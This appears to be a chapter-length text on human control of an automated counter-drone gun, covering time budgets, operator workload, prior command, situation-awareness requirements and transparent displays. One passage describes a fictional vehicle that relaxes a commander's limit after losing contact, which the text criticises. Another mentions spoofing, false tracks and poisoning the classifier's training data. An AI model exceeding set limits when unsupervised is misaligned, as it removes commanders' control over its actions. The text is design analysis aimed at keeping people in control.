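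The patterns in this series are numbered by complexity, not by quality of control. van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason for every move away from direct, real-time control because the later patterns need more sophisticated machines and make it harder to say who is responsible. A fast pace, radio silence, poor links and large numbers of machines favour the later patterns, while unpredictability and high risk favour the earlier ones. For a gun that defends a base next to a civilian airport, some conditions favour the later patterns and others the earlier ones. Designers cannot resolve that conflict from the patterns alone, so they have to calculate whether the seconds available are enough for a person to intervene.

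### Counting the seconds

A time budget compares the time available before an action becomes irreversible with the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. In an example with invented numbers, a drone flies at 40 metres per second towards a base defended by a gun. The radar begins to track the drone at 3,000 metres, and the gun must engage it before it comes within 1,000 metres. The drone covers the 2,000 metres between those points in 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 seconds.

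| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The software classifies the object | 8 | 8 |
| The operator notices the new symbol | 3 | 11 |
| The operator understands what the object is and what it is doing | 15 | 26 |
| The operator decides | 10 | 36 |
| The operator acts and the gun responds | 3 | 39 |

That leaves a margin of 11 seconds, so approval control is feasible for this drone. But a drone flying faster than about 51 metres per second (2,000 ÷ 39) would leave too little time. At 40 metres per second, the radar has to pick up the drone at 2,560 metres or more (1,000 + 40 × 39). Rain that shortened the tracking range by 500 metres would therefore leave the operator too little time to decide, even though nothing on the panel had changed.

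The 15 seconds for understanding cover only what the operator can learn from the screen. A 20-second call to the neighbouring unit would raise the total to 59 seconds, and the check would come too late. The designers could put friendly flight plans on the display, or the commander could keep friendly drones away. Without either measure, the operator can press the button in time only by skipping the check.

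A second drone that appears at the same moment adds 28 seconds, because the operator has to understand, decide and act again. The total of 67 seconds exceeds the 50 available. The second drone would have to appear at least 17 seconds later, or 680 metres behind the first, and with that minimum gap the operator would finish exactly at the deadline. The operator would be too late for a third drone at the same spacing, because its deadline would be 34 + 50 = 84 seconds after the first drone appeared and the operator would need until second 95. One person can keep up with a steady stream only if the drones come at least 28 seconds apart, and an attacker has no reason to space them that way.

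A second operator would help. If the two needed five seconds to agree who takes which drone, each would finish in 44 seconds. This is distributed real-time control, and it works as long as there are as many free operators as drones.

Under veto control, the available time ends when the gun fires, which may be much earlier than the last safe moment. If the gun fires as soon as it has classified the drone, it fires at second 8, three seconds before the operator notices the symbol. To give the operator a usable veto, the specification has to state how long the gun will wait. Waiting lets the drone come closer and leaves less time to fire again after a miss. At second 8 the drone is 2,680 metres away and 42 seconds remain, while at second 39 it is 1,440 metres away and 11 seconds remain. A supplier who advertises both the earliest possible shot and a human veto is probably counting the same seconds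 both as time for the operator to decide and as time for the gun to fire again.

At 300 metres per second the window is only 6.7 seconds. That is too short for a person to approve or veto the shot, so the commander can only set limits in advance. The classifier would also be too slow, because it takes 8 seconds and by then the object would be 600 metres from the base. Unless the base buys a faster classifier or a radar with a longer range, the commander's limits would have to use facts that the radar can measure almost at once, such as speed, height and direction. Fighter jets can also fly at 300 metres per second, so the commander of an air base would have to exclude the corridors that its own jets use, or forbid them to fly that fast near the gun.

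### Why the slow responses have to fit

Operators who take 39 seconds on average may still often take longer than 50. Suppose the average comes from 100 trials, and operators took longer than 50 seconds in ten of them. If each response in real use had the same one-in-ten chance of being late, independently of the others, the chance of at least one late response in a series of ten drones would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A late response lets an attacker through under approval control and may lead to the loss of a friendly drone under veto control.

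Operators also tend to respond most slowly in the cases they are there to handle. An operator can quickly confirm an attacker that three sensors agree on, but a returning drone with a broken transmitter takes longer because the evidence conflicts. If trials contain 95 easy objects and five ambiguous ones, the average response time mostly reflects the easy ones. The designers should look at the ambiguous objects separately and require nearly all of those responses to fit within the available time. The exact proportion depends on how much harm a late response would do.

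They also need to time the whole sequence. Adding the average times for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting gives the correct average total, but adding the slowest times generally does not give the slowest total. An operator who is unusually slow to notice may decide at normal speed, so the sum is too pessimistic. A tired operator may be slow at every step, in which case the sum is about right. Only a trial that runs from the radar's first contact to the gun's response can show which is true.

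Much of the research on how fast people take over from automation concerns cars. In simulators, drivers usually get their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of an alarm, but some need much longer, and even then they may not yet understand the traffic. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues note in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that a driver may not have enough time when a partly automated car meets a situation it cannot handle. The same problem arises for a drone pilot they describe, who has to make a split-second decision about a strike.

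The driving times do not transfer well to the gun's operator. A driver can see the road, has years of practice and, in most experiments, gets an alarm when it is time to act. The operator sees symbols on a display, may never have encountered a friendly drone with a broken transmitter, and gets no alarm when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. Driving studies could at best suggest plausible times for noticing an alert and moving a hand. The 25 seconds allowed for understanding and deciding make up most of the human part of the time budget, and the project has to measure how long those steps take with its own operators, on its own display, including after hours in which nothing has happened.

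### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The commander may also want one operator to look after several machines. Human-robot interaction researchers call the largest number one person can handle the "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time and treat fan-out as one measure of how much of a person's attention each robot takes.

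The estimate assumes that the operator attends to the drones in turn. Suppose the base has N patrol drones, and each can fly for 240 seconds without attention and then needs 40 seconds of it. While one drone flies alone, the operator has to attend to the other N − 1, which takes (N − 1) × 40 seconds. This has to fit into 240 seconds, so N can be at most 240 ÷ 40 + 1 = 7. In general, fan-out is neglect time (here 240 seconds) divided by interaction time (40 seconds), plus one. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood write it as activity time divided by interaction time, which also gives seven if activity time covers the whole 280-second cycle.

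Seven is an upper bound because the calculation assumes that the operator always knows which drone needs help and turns to it at once. In practice, a drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has lost track and does not notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting to the model. If lost awareness adds 40 seconds to each interaction, each one takes 80 seconds, and the estimate falls to 240 ÷ 80 + 1 = 4. The base then needs almost twice as many operators, even though the drones fly as well and the operator issues commands as fast as before.

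The formula also assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent. Robots that push a box together are not independent, because the operator has to keep them in step. Neither are guns that defend the same base, because they may need no attention all night and then all need it in the same minute when a raid arrives. A fan-out calculated over the whole night could be large, yet the time budget shows that one operator cannot judge even two simultaneous drones. Published fan-outs range from a single robot that occupies two or three operators to twelve or more robots under one operator, so a figure from another task is of little use here.

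Neglect time also depends on the threshold used to define it. A gun can keep hitting its targets for hours without attention, so by that measure its neglect time is long. Olsen and Wood similarly distinguish how long a robot can act on its own from how long people are willing to leave it unsupervised. For a weapon, neglect time should end when the gun may next do something that a person would want to prevent, which could be within seconds during a raid.

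### The case for prior command

If people cannot keep up in real time, militaries could stop requiring them to and concentrate on the orders commanders give beforehand. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue for this in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They took the term from Devitt but base it on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why while leaving the method to them. The commander states an intent and sets constraints, and the machine acts on its own within those constraints.

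They give three reasons why warfare differs from other uses of robots. Armed forces intend to harm, so they need strong assurance and clear accountability. They face a thinking enemy who will jam a communications link that control depends on. They also try to decide faster than that enemy, an advantage they lose if every step waits for a person. The time budget for an object moving at 300 metres per second supports the last reason. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposals like Article 36's overlook the many roles of human judgement before anyone activates the weapon.

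The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and they find this too restrictive. NATO's working description is broader and would include a commander who sets a narrow sector, limits the hours and can withdraw the authority, which Hepworth and colleagues would class as command.

Hepworth and colleagues have a more substantial disagreement with the patterns about prediction. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that goal-based control requires the operator to predict what the machine will do in the conditions it is likely to meet. Hepworth and colleagues think such prediction may not always be possible, so they would shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences. Hussein Abbass co-wrote both works. Shaping may be enough for a supply vehicle, since a strange detour does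 little harm. But a commander who cannot predict which objects a gun will fire at has no basis for judging whether switching it on is lawful.

Their main example is fictional and involves no weapon. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover, asks the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and wants to be notified and given a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a request, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when contact returns.

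This is probably the right behaviour for a wounded soldier, since waiting could kill him, but it is a dangerous model for weapons. Once the link had failed, the vehicle relaxed the commander's limit to serve the larger purpose. A gun built on that principle could lose contact and fire at an object outside its sector because it ranked protecting the base above staying within the sector. The commander's later approval could not undo the harm to anyone on board. When a weapon loses its link, its limits should stay the same or tighten, and only a person should be able to widen them.

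Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mission command fits machines imperfectly. Drawing on earlier work, they list mutual trust as inapplicable, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. They also warn that soldiers may attribute feelings to a machine. A supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function could look loyal, and soldiers might then rely on a relationship that does not exist. A human subordinate who receives a vague order can recognise a situation the commander did not have in mind, but a machine may not, in which case the commander's intent must already include the exception.

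Limits set in advance are weakest against events the planner did not foresee. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a person who plans a drone's low flight over a village so that it avoids the sacred buildings, but a funeral procession is moving along the route when the drone arrives. The planner considered the village's religious life and still missed the event, and no one is watching who could turn the drone away. The researchers say such a surprise would reveal an error in anticipation, and that the planner could lose control as a result. By that standard, two planners could prepare equally well, and one might lack control only because their drone met a procession. A commander cannot apply this test before the flight, so it is more useful to ask how often surprises occur in such a place and what the drone does when it meets one.

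The longer the period of automatic fire a commander authorises, the more likely it is that an unforeseen object will enter the gun's sector during it. As a rough example, suppose such objects enter at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance of at least one entering is about 10 per cent in two hours and about 45 per cent in twelve. Doubling the size of the sector would double the rate if the traffic were evenly spread. The commander can lower the rate by planning better, for example by collecting flight plans from every neighbouring unit, but in a busy place it will not come near zero.

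Devitt also suggests changing the tempo of events in simulation before an operation so that people engage with what may happen. Commanders could watch a six-second attack at a tenth of its speed and see where the limits they set would have let the gun hit a friendly jet. This improves foresight, but commanders can rehearse only the situations that someone thinks of.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single solution for all weapons. Among other roles, they want human operators to act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. Prior command cannot fill that role by itself because the malfunction happens after the command. It can partly fill the role if the gun's authority to fire expires unless a person renews it, and if the gun must abort when, for example, an object climbs or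 slows in a way that attackers do not.

Prior command is therefore defensible for the counter-drone gun when it is used for a short time against very fast objects, in a narrow sector where no friendly or civilian traffic is expected. A fast object in crowded airspace is more difficult, because the operator has no time to judge it and the commander cannot foresee what else will be there. The base could buy a longer-range radar, move the gun or close the airspace. If it can do none of these, it has no acceptable form of control for that situation, and the gun should not fire automatically.

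## Specifying what the operator must know

The time budget for the counter-drone gun gives the operator 15 seconds to understand what an object is and what it is doing. That may be plenty of time if the screen shows the right facts, but an operator who has to search for them may have far too little. The project therefore needs a written list of what each person must know before anyone designs a screen. Human-factors specialists usually write this list using goal-directed task analysis.

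### From goals to information

Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes the method (SA stands for situation awareness). Analysts begin with the goals a person must achieve to do the job, then list the decisions that serve each goal and the information each decision requires. They sort this information by level of situation awareness, based on whether the person must perceive it, comprehend it or project it into the future.

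One of the gun operator's goals is to keep the gun from hitting friendly aircraft, and this involves deciding whether to veto a shot at a particular object. When analysts ask what the operator needs to know to decide, the answer will probably be "whose drone it is and how long I have" rather than "bearing and speed". Knowing whose drone it is requires comprehension, which the operator can reach from the object's position, the state of its transmitter and the neighbouring units' flight plans. The time left is a projection from the object's distance and speed and the gun's waiting time before it fires. The analysts keep asking until they reach facts that a sensor, a document or a colleague can supply.

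Linking each piece of information to a decision the operator makes also helps designers choose what to leave out. For example, if nobody can name an operator's decision that depends on the temperature of the gun's power supply, that figure belongs on the maintenance technician's screen.

Most of the material comes from people who do the job. Instructors at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy took part in a full published example, *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, and quality specialists at the Atlanta control centre reviewed it. Haffaci (2021) interviewed ship pilots to find out what they need to know when docking. A new gun has no experienced operators, so analysts have to question people who use similar systems and talk them through invented raids. The analysts will probably miss some decisions, and should revise the list after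 the first exercises.

Existing counter-drone systems are a good starting point for specifying what operators must know. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, draw on trials of systems from several manufacturers. Operators have to tell drones from birds and friendly objects from unknown ones, follow a track from one sensor to another, and alert the right authority, sometimes all within a few tens of seconds. Small drones can look like birds on radar and disappear behind terrain. Radio identification can fail when a drone flies autonomously and transmits little.

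The table applies the method to the gun. Its contents are illustrative.

| Subject | Decision it serves | Perceive | Comprehend | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside: tracks | Which object to judge first | Position, height and speed of each object | Which one threatens the base most | When each will pass the last safe point for a shot |
| Outside: friendly aircraft | Whether to stop a shot | Flight plans; missing transmitter signals | Whether a "hostile" object matches a friendly flight | When friendly aircraft will enter the sector |
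| Outside: civilians | Whether a shot is acceptable | Aircraft with people on board; people below | Whether the shot or its debris could hit them | Whether they will still be there when the gun fires |
| AI system: mode | Whether the operator has to act | Approval, veto or automatic fire | What happens if the operator does nothing | When the mode will change |
| AI system: data quality | Whether to seek another source | Which sensors see the object, and when each last did | Whether the evidence is fresh and independent | Whether rain or terrain will soon break the track |
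| AI system: confidence | Whether to check the classification | The classifier's score and its second choice | How often that score has been right for such objects | Whether better evidence will arrive in time |
| AI system: known limits | Whether to distrust the classifier | Present weather, traffic and transmitter faults | Whether trials found errors in these conditions | Whether such conditions will arise later in the shift |
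| AI system: next action | Whether to stop or redirect the gun | The object the gun has selected | Whether the choice fits the commander's orders | When the gun will fire, and at what afterwards |
| Team: authority | Whom to ask | Who can veto a shot or change the sector | Whether that person can answer in time | When the authority expires or passes to someone else |
| Team: workload | Whether to hand an object over | How many objects each operator has | Who is falling behind | Who will be free before the deadline |

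An operator could not read all of this for every object in 15 seconds and should not have to. The mode and the holder of the veto change rarely, so the operator can learn them at the start of a shift and needs an alert only when they change. Training has to build the classifier's weaknesses into the operator's mental model, so that the screen only has to show whether the conditions that cause trouble are present. Each shot also changes the situation, because debris may clutter the radar and an attacker may turn. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) includes this feedback from action to situation in its account of Endsley's model and calls accurate projection the hallmark of a skilled expert. A specification that leaves all projection to the operator therefore depends on having an expert in the cabin on every shift.

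The analysts make a cell of the table testable by adding a deadline. The time budget includes 10 seconds for deciding and three for pressing the button and waiting for the gun to respond, so the requirement could read: "When an object classified as hostile matches a friendly flight plan, the operator can say so at least 13 seconds before the gun fires." A supplier can't meet that requirement by storing the flight plans in a menu that operators never open.

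### What a colleague knows

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require, and the National Academies adopt this definition. A team can therefore fail even if one member knows everything relevant. In the opening case, the neighbouring unit's knowledge did not help because it never reached the person with the stop button.

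Shared situation awareness is a narrower idea, the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know. The gun's operator and the officer in the air-defence centre both need to know which of them holds the veto, which friendly drones are flying and where the gun may fire. The officer doesn't need the age of every radar track, and the operator doesn't need the fuel state of the fighters. If both received everything, the shared items would be harder to find. *Is it really better to share* describes a choice between one picture for everybody and different but compatible pictures. For a weapon, different pictures are acceptable as long as they agree on the few items that decide whether a shot is permitted.

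An analysis therefore has to cover each role separately. *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams* did this for officers in US Army brigades. Comparing the lists shows which items two roles share and which items one role has to send to another. For each item that has to be sent, the specification should name a sender, a receiver and a deadline. Each extra person in the chain makes a warning less likely to arrive in time. If it passes through three people who each have a 95 per cent chance of passing it on in time, its chance of arriving in time is only about 86 per cent (0.95³). A direct link from the neighbouring unit's flight planner to the gun's display would remove two of those steps, although someone would then have to notice when the link fails.

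Teams that form at short notice have additional problems because their members, according to the academies, often work in different places, join and leave at different times, use different terms and hold different security clearances. A neighbouring unit might be unable to tell the operator about a secret reconnaissance flight, but it could still send the resulting restriction, for example "no firing north of the runway from 02:00 to 02:20", which is all the operator needs.

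Shared awareness also depends on a person's place in the organisation. Saner (2009) measured it in a military command structure and found that it was better the further people were from the hub, a central joint team. The people who coordinate everyone else may therefore share the least understanding of the situation with their colleagues. A specification should require the air-defence centre's understanding to be checked as carefully as the operator's.

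The table includes workload for a similar reason. An operator who is falling behind may be the last to notice, so a colleague or supervisor also needs to see the operator's workload. The academies add that people can hand work over in time only if they are aware of their own fatigue and lack of training.

### How well awareness predicts performance

The 47 studies that the academies cite come from a 2021 review by Endsley, which Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, describe as an analysis of 243 studies. Of those that measured awareness objectively, usually by questioning people during a task, 89 per cent found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. A correlation of 0 means that the two have no linear relation, and 1 means that performance rises exactly in step with awareness. Squaring 0.46 gives the share of the variation in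 performance that goes with variation in awareness, about 21 per cent.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that this figure is too high because Endsley averaged only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They re-examined 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations, of which her filter would have removed 124. Including them all lowered the average to 0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Individual results could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, since the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving details, usually because they were not significant.

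The 89 per cent figure has a related weakness. Endsley counted a study as a full success if at least one of its correlations was significant. Half the papers had 24 participants or fewer, and a typical paper reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation is 0.29, such a paper has a 79 per cent chance of at least one significant result. If there were no relation, the chance would be about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³, for independent tests). A high success rate is therefore good evidence that some relation exists, but it doesn't show whether that relation is strong or moderate.

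Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In a systematic search, Bakdash (2021) and other researchers at the laboratory collected 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60, and they warned that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, also finds a moderate positive relation.

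Endsley and Sasangohar reply that the laboratory's work ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. The objection has merit, because knowing the flight plans should help an operator spare friendly drones, but nobody would expect it to help with reloading. An average over every possible pairing will therefore understate how strongly the relevant pairs are related. However, researchers have to choose those pairs before they see the results, rather than pick whichever ones turn out to be statistically significant. They can use goal-directed task analysis to make that choice, because each row of the table lists a piece of knowledge and the decision it should improve. The project can then test that pairing with its own operators.

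The weak average correlation between awareness and performance has other possible causes that apply to the gun. An operator may understand everything but be unable to spare the friendly drone because the only control is a button that stops the whole gun. The measure of performance may also be wrong. If 95 of 100 objects are attackers, an operator who never looks at the screen and never uses the veto will be right 95 times. And a correlation alone doesn't show that awareness caused the good performance, since skilled operators may have both. Better information therefore doesn't guarantee better results, but it is still necessary for human control because NATO's working description requires informed choices, which an operator who is right by luck has not made.

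### Whether awareness belongs to people or systems

Some researchers think situation awareness should be studied in the whole system rather than in the individual operator. Stanton, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), assumes that in distributed teamwork cognitive processes occur at the level of the whole system, which includes machines as well as people. An article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2021) argues that no one person or machine has all the awareness a complex system needs, and that breakdowns occur because designers have not fully considered what information the automation needs or what it has to pass on to people. Salmon and Plant, in *Distributed situation awareness*, extend the idea to whole societies and recommend it for problems such as AI and disinformation.

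In the air base case, this approach also raises the question of what information the gun should receive, which a list for the operator alone would miss. If the classifier had the friendly flight plans, it might never have marked the returning drone as hostile. The operator would then also need to know whether the gun has tonight's plans or last night's.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, instead criticizes accident reports, which often give "loss of situation awareness" as the cause of a crash or a friendly-fire incident. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find something the operator failed to notice, so the phrase may only restate that things went wrong. In 2004 Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had already questioned whether anyone could prove a theory of this kind false. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) replies to Dekker by defending the distributed account of situation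 awareness. It agrees that the concept would deserve his criticism if it treated the person as a broken component, but argues that systems, rather than individual people, lose situation awareness.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that both lines of criticism misread her model. Her main worry about the distributed account is that it could suggest that the necessary knowledge only has to exist somewhere in the system. Its supporters say this misrepresents them, because they are concerned with how the parts interact. Endsley and Sasangohar consider Dekker and Hollnagel's critique to have been "thoroughly debunked" in 2008, when Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens explained how situation awareness differs from attention, workload and performance.

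That claim is too strong, because a concept can be distinct from performance even if investigators misuse it. The best protection against the problem Dekker describes is a list of requirements written before any accident. After a wrong shot, investigators can compare the list with the information the operator received. If the list required the flight plan and nobody sent it, it would be false to say that the operator lost awareness.

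The distributed approach and Endsley's are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) themselves conclude in *State-Of-Science* that no single approach fits every problem and that researchers should match the model to the case. For the gun, the distributed approach is good at finding missing connections between the classifier, the neighbouring unit and the cabin. But the specification also has to state what the person who holds the veto must know by the deadline, because that person makes the decision.

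### Where specifications go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to specify raw data instead of the information the operator needs from it. A contract might require the screen to show the distance and speed of every object. An operator who sees "2,200 m" and "40 m/s" must still subtract 1,000 metres, the distance at which it becomes too late to engage, and divide by the speed to learn that 30 seconds remain. The display meets the contract, but the operator loses some of those seconds doing the arithmetic. Doroftei and colleagues describe a general tension between giving operators rich information and keeping it manageable.

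The opposite mistake, showing the operator a conclusion without the evidence for it, is just as serious. The red symbol in the opening case did this with the classifier's conclusion. The requirements therefore need to link each conclusion to the few facts that could overturn it, such as a silent transmitter or a single faint radar return.

Specifications can also describe the outside world in detail and omit the state of the AI. The academies' list of what people should know about an AI includes its status, performance, goals, the validity of its data, its confidence and its projected actions. Leaving out even one of these can mislead the operator. If the radar loses a drone flying at 40 metres per second and the drone's symbol stays still, the drone may be 200 metres from the symbol after five seconds. Confidence is particularly easy to misread. An AI may give an object a score that, in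 trials, was correct for 95 out of 100 objects identified as attackers. If those trials included hardly any friendly drones with broken transmitters, the score is almost useless for recognising one, which is when the operator needs it most.

It is also a mistake to assume that sensor data is reliable, because an enemy can attack the operator's information as well as the base. The academies distinguish obvious attacks, such as shutting down a trusted sensor, from subtle ones that alter the system's incoming data. An attacker could copy a friendly drone's identification signal, add false tracks to the network that feeds the gun, or poison the classifier's training data so that it treats a certain kind of attack drone as friendly. All the equipment would then appear to be working normally.

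Agreement between sensors offers less protection when their errors are not independent. If a radar and a camera each misidentify one friendly drone in ten, and their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same drone only once in a hundred times. But if the radar aims the camera, or both reports pass through the same computer, a single attack can corrupt both. The operator therefore needs to know which sources are independent, and at least one source should be outside the gun's network. A telephone line to the neighbouring unit would do, provided the time budget includes the call.

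The specification also cannot rely on operators to spot a good forgery. In 2022 the academies still listed ways of helping people to detect such attacks as a research need. The project has to decide in advance what the gun does when its data are in doubt. For example, it could require an operator to approve shots that the gun would normally fire unless someone vetoed them. An enemy who can trigger the doubt at will can then slow the gun down just before a raid, so commanders will have to weigh that risk for each base. Operators also need to know whether a warning means that a sensor has failed, that sensors disagree or that someone has probably tampered with the data, since each calls for a different response.

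## Designing displays that show what the system is doing and will do

The counter-drone gun's operator has 15 seconds to understand an object, so a flight plan two menus away is almost useless. Once the project has listed what the operator must know, its designers have to decide which facts to put on the main screen, when, and in what form. Much of the military research on this question uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, presented in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what a display should show about an "agent", meaning software that pursues a goal and chooses its own actions.

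### What the display shows at each level

At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing, what goal it is pursuing and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints that shaped it. Level 3 adds the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. The table applies the levels to the friendly drone with the broken transmitter, 11 seconds after the radar first tracks it. It uses the invented timings from the time budget and assumes a gun that waits until second 39 to fire.

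| Level | What the operator wants to know | What the gun's display could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1: current actions and plans | What is the gun doing? | Veto mode; the barrel is following object 14; the gun will fire at it unless the operator stops it |
| 2: reasoning | Why? | Classified as hostile because it is small, low and sends no identification signal; one radar sees it, the camera does not; its position matches a friendly flight plan |
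| 3: projection and uncertainty | What will happen next, and how sure is that? | The gun fires in 28 seconds; the last safe moment for a shot is in 39 seconds; debris would fall on open ground; trials included very few friendly drones without a signal |

The flight plan in the level 2 row would not appear there automatically. If the classifier doesn't use flight plans, a display that perfectly reproduced its reasoning would omit the one fact that could save the drone. Designers therefore have to add evidence from outside the software, particularly evidence that contradicts its output.

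In Endsley's account of situation awareness, people cannot project what will happen until they understand what is happening. Chen and colleagues treat their own levels as separate, so a display can combine them as needed. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. That could be enough for choosing between two supply routes, but not for supervising the gun. "Fires in 28 seconds, will probably hit" would be just as true if the target were the base's own drone instead of an attacker, so the operator also needs at least one line from level 2.

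Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust, because a display that reveals how often the software fails should make people trust it less. They want operators to accept the software's correct proposals and reject its wrong ones. They also count it as a failure when an operator rightly rejects a proposal but replaces it with another mistake. For example, the gun's operator might turn the barrel away from the friendly drone and towards a second friendly drone.

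Some of their example graphics would suit the gun. In one prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles, a proposed route appears on the map as a dashed line and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. The gun's display could draw a dashed line from the barrel to the next target and make the line solid once the operator can no longer cancel the shot. Another design uses the largest icons for the vehicles that can arrive soonest and fades the icons of those that lack the right equipment, so an operator can quickly see why the software passed over the nearest vehicle.

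Putting everything into one symbol works less well. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness. They noted that operators would have to memorise too many combinations and that two different states could look almost the same. An elaborate symbol that operators can't decode in time can hide the evidence, as the plain red symbol in the opening case did by leaving it out.

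### Transparency before the decision, explanation after it

Display transparency and explanation help people understand a system at different times. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley argues that transparency supports situation awareness because it covers the present and near future, while explanations are mostly retrospective and build a person's mental model of the system. During a raid, the operator needs to see that object 14 matches a flight plan. After the shift, an explanation of how the classifier treats a missing identification signal would help the operator expect the resulting error next time.

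Reading time is one reason for the division. At an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, which is two thirds of the time the operator has to understand the object. The National Academies also link transparency to real-time understanding of what an AI system is doing.

Transparency and explanation overlap at level 2 of the model. A reason shown next to a proposal has the content of an explanation, but the operator uses it for the decision at hand. An officer who has an hour to approve a list of targets from a decision-support system can read long explanations and act on them. An explanation of Monday's misclassification also becomes information about the future if the commander uses it to set Tuesday's sector. Researchers are still defining the two terms, as Verhagen (2026) does in part of a doctoral thesis at Delft. For a designer, the most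 practical way to tell them apart is by when the person has to use the information.

A project could try to avoid the choice by adding an explanation panel to the operator's screen. Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers such visualisations an important way to make machine learning less opaque. But she warns that they make the interaction more complex, which can itself compromise human control. The operator then has to interpret both the raid and the panel under time pressure.

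Explanations written by a language model carry a further risk, because the model can give a fluent reason that played no part in the classifier's calculation. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers if the explanation was inconsistent or if the model supplied sources. They were answering factual questions, but the problem would be worse for a gun operator who has no time to check a source. During a raid, the display should use short fixed phrases that each correspond to a measured fact, such as "no identification signal". The system can give free-text explanations at the debriefing, where an engineer can compare them with the log.

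### Experiments with reasons and predictions

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing software's reasons helps people catch its bad advice. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city on three half-hour missions, while also searching camera feeds for enemies and answering questions from headquarters. The software proposed 18 route changes in all, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones, much as a neighbouring unit's flight plan would for a gun crew. One group saw only the proposals, a second also saw a reason for each, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it.

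Participants who saw no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong proposals. Those who saw reasons accepted 1.14, but those who also saw the age of the information accepted 2.65. Wright and colleagues attribute this increase to ambiguity. A participant who read that a report was four hours old still had to guess whether it was true. If the gun's display shows how old a radar contact is, it should therefore also show what the age means. For a drone flying at 40 metres per second, it could draw a circle around the last known position, with a radius that grows by 40 metres every second.

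The group with the most helpful display, which showed reasons alone, gave the software the lowest usability ratings of the three. Its trust scores were also the lowest, at 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 for the group without reasons and 61.6 for the group that also saw ages, although only the difference from the 61.6 was statistically significant. A buyer who chose among these displays by user preference could therefore have rejected the most helpful one.

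Wright and colleagues then ran a second experiment that also gave participants information about the alternative route. The software's reasons made little difference to how often participants accepted wrong proposals. People who can see the relevant facts may have less need for the software to explain them. This is a good reason to put the flight plans on the gun's display before spending money on explanations of the classifier.

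In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software was wrong on three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with each level of transparency.

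*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each. In each mission, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle. The software was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how the software weighed qualities such as speed and fuel use. In the other half, it also showed how the software had made its calculations and how rain or other conditions would affect each vehicle. Students made more accurate decisions with the fuller display.

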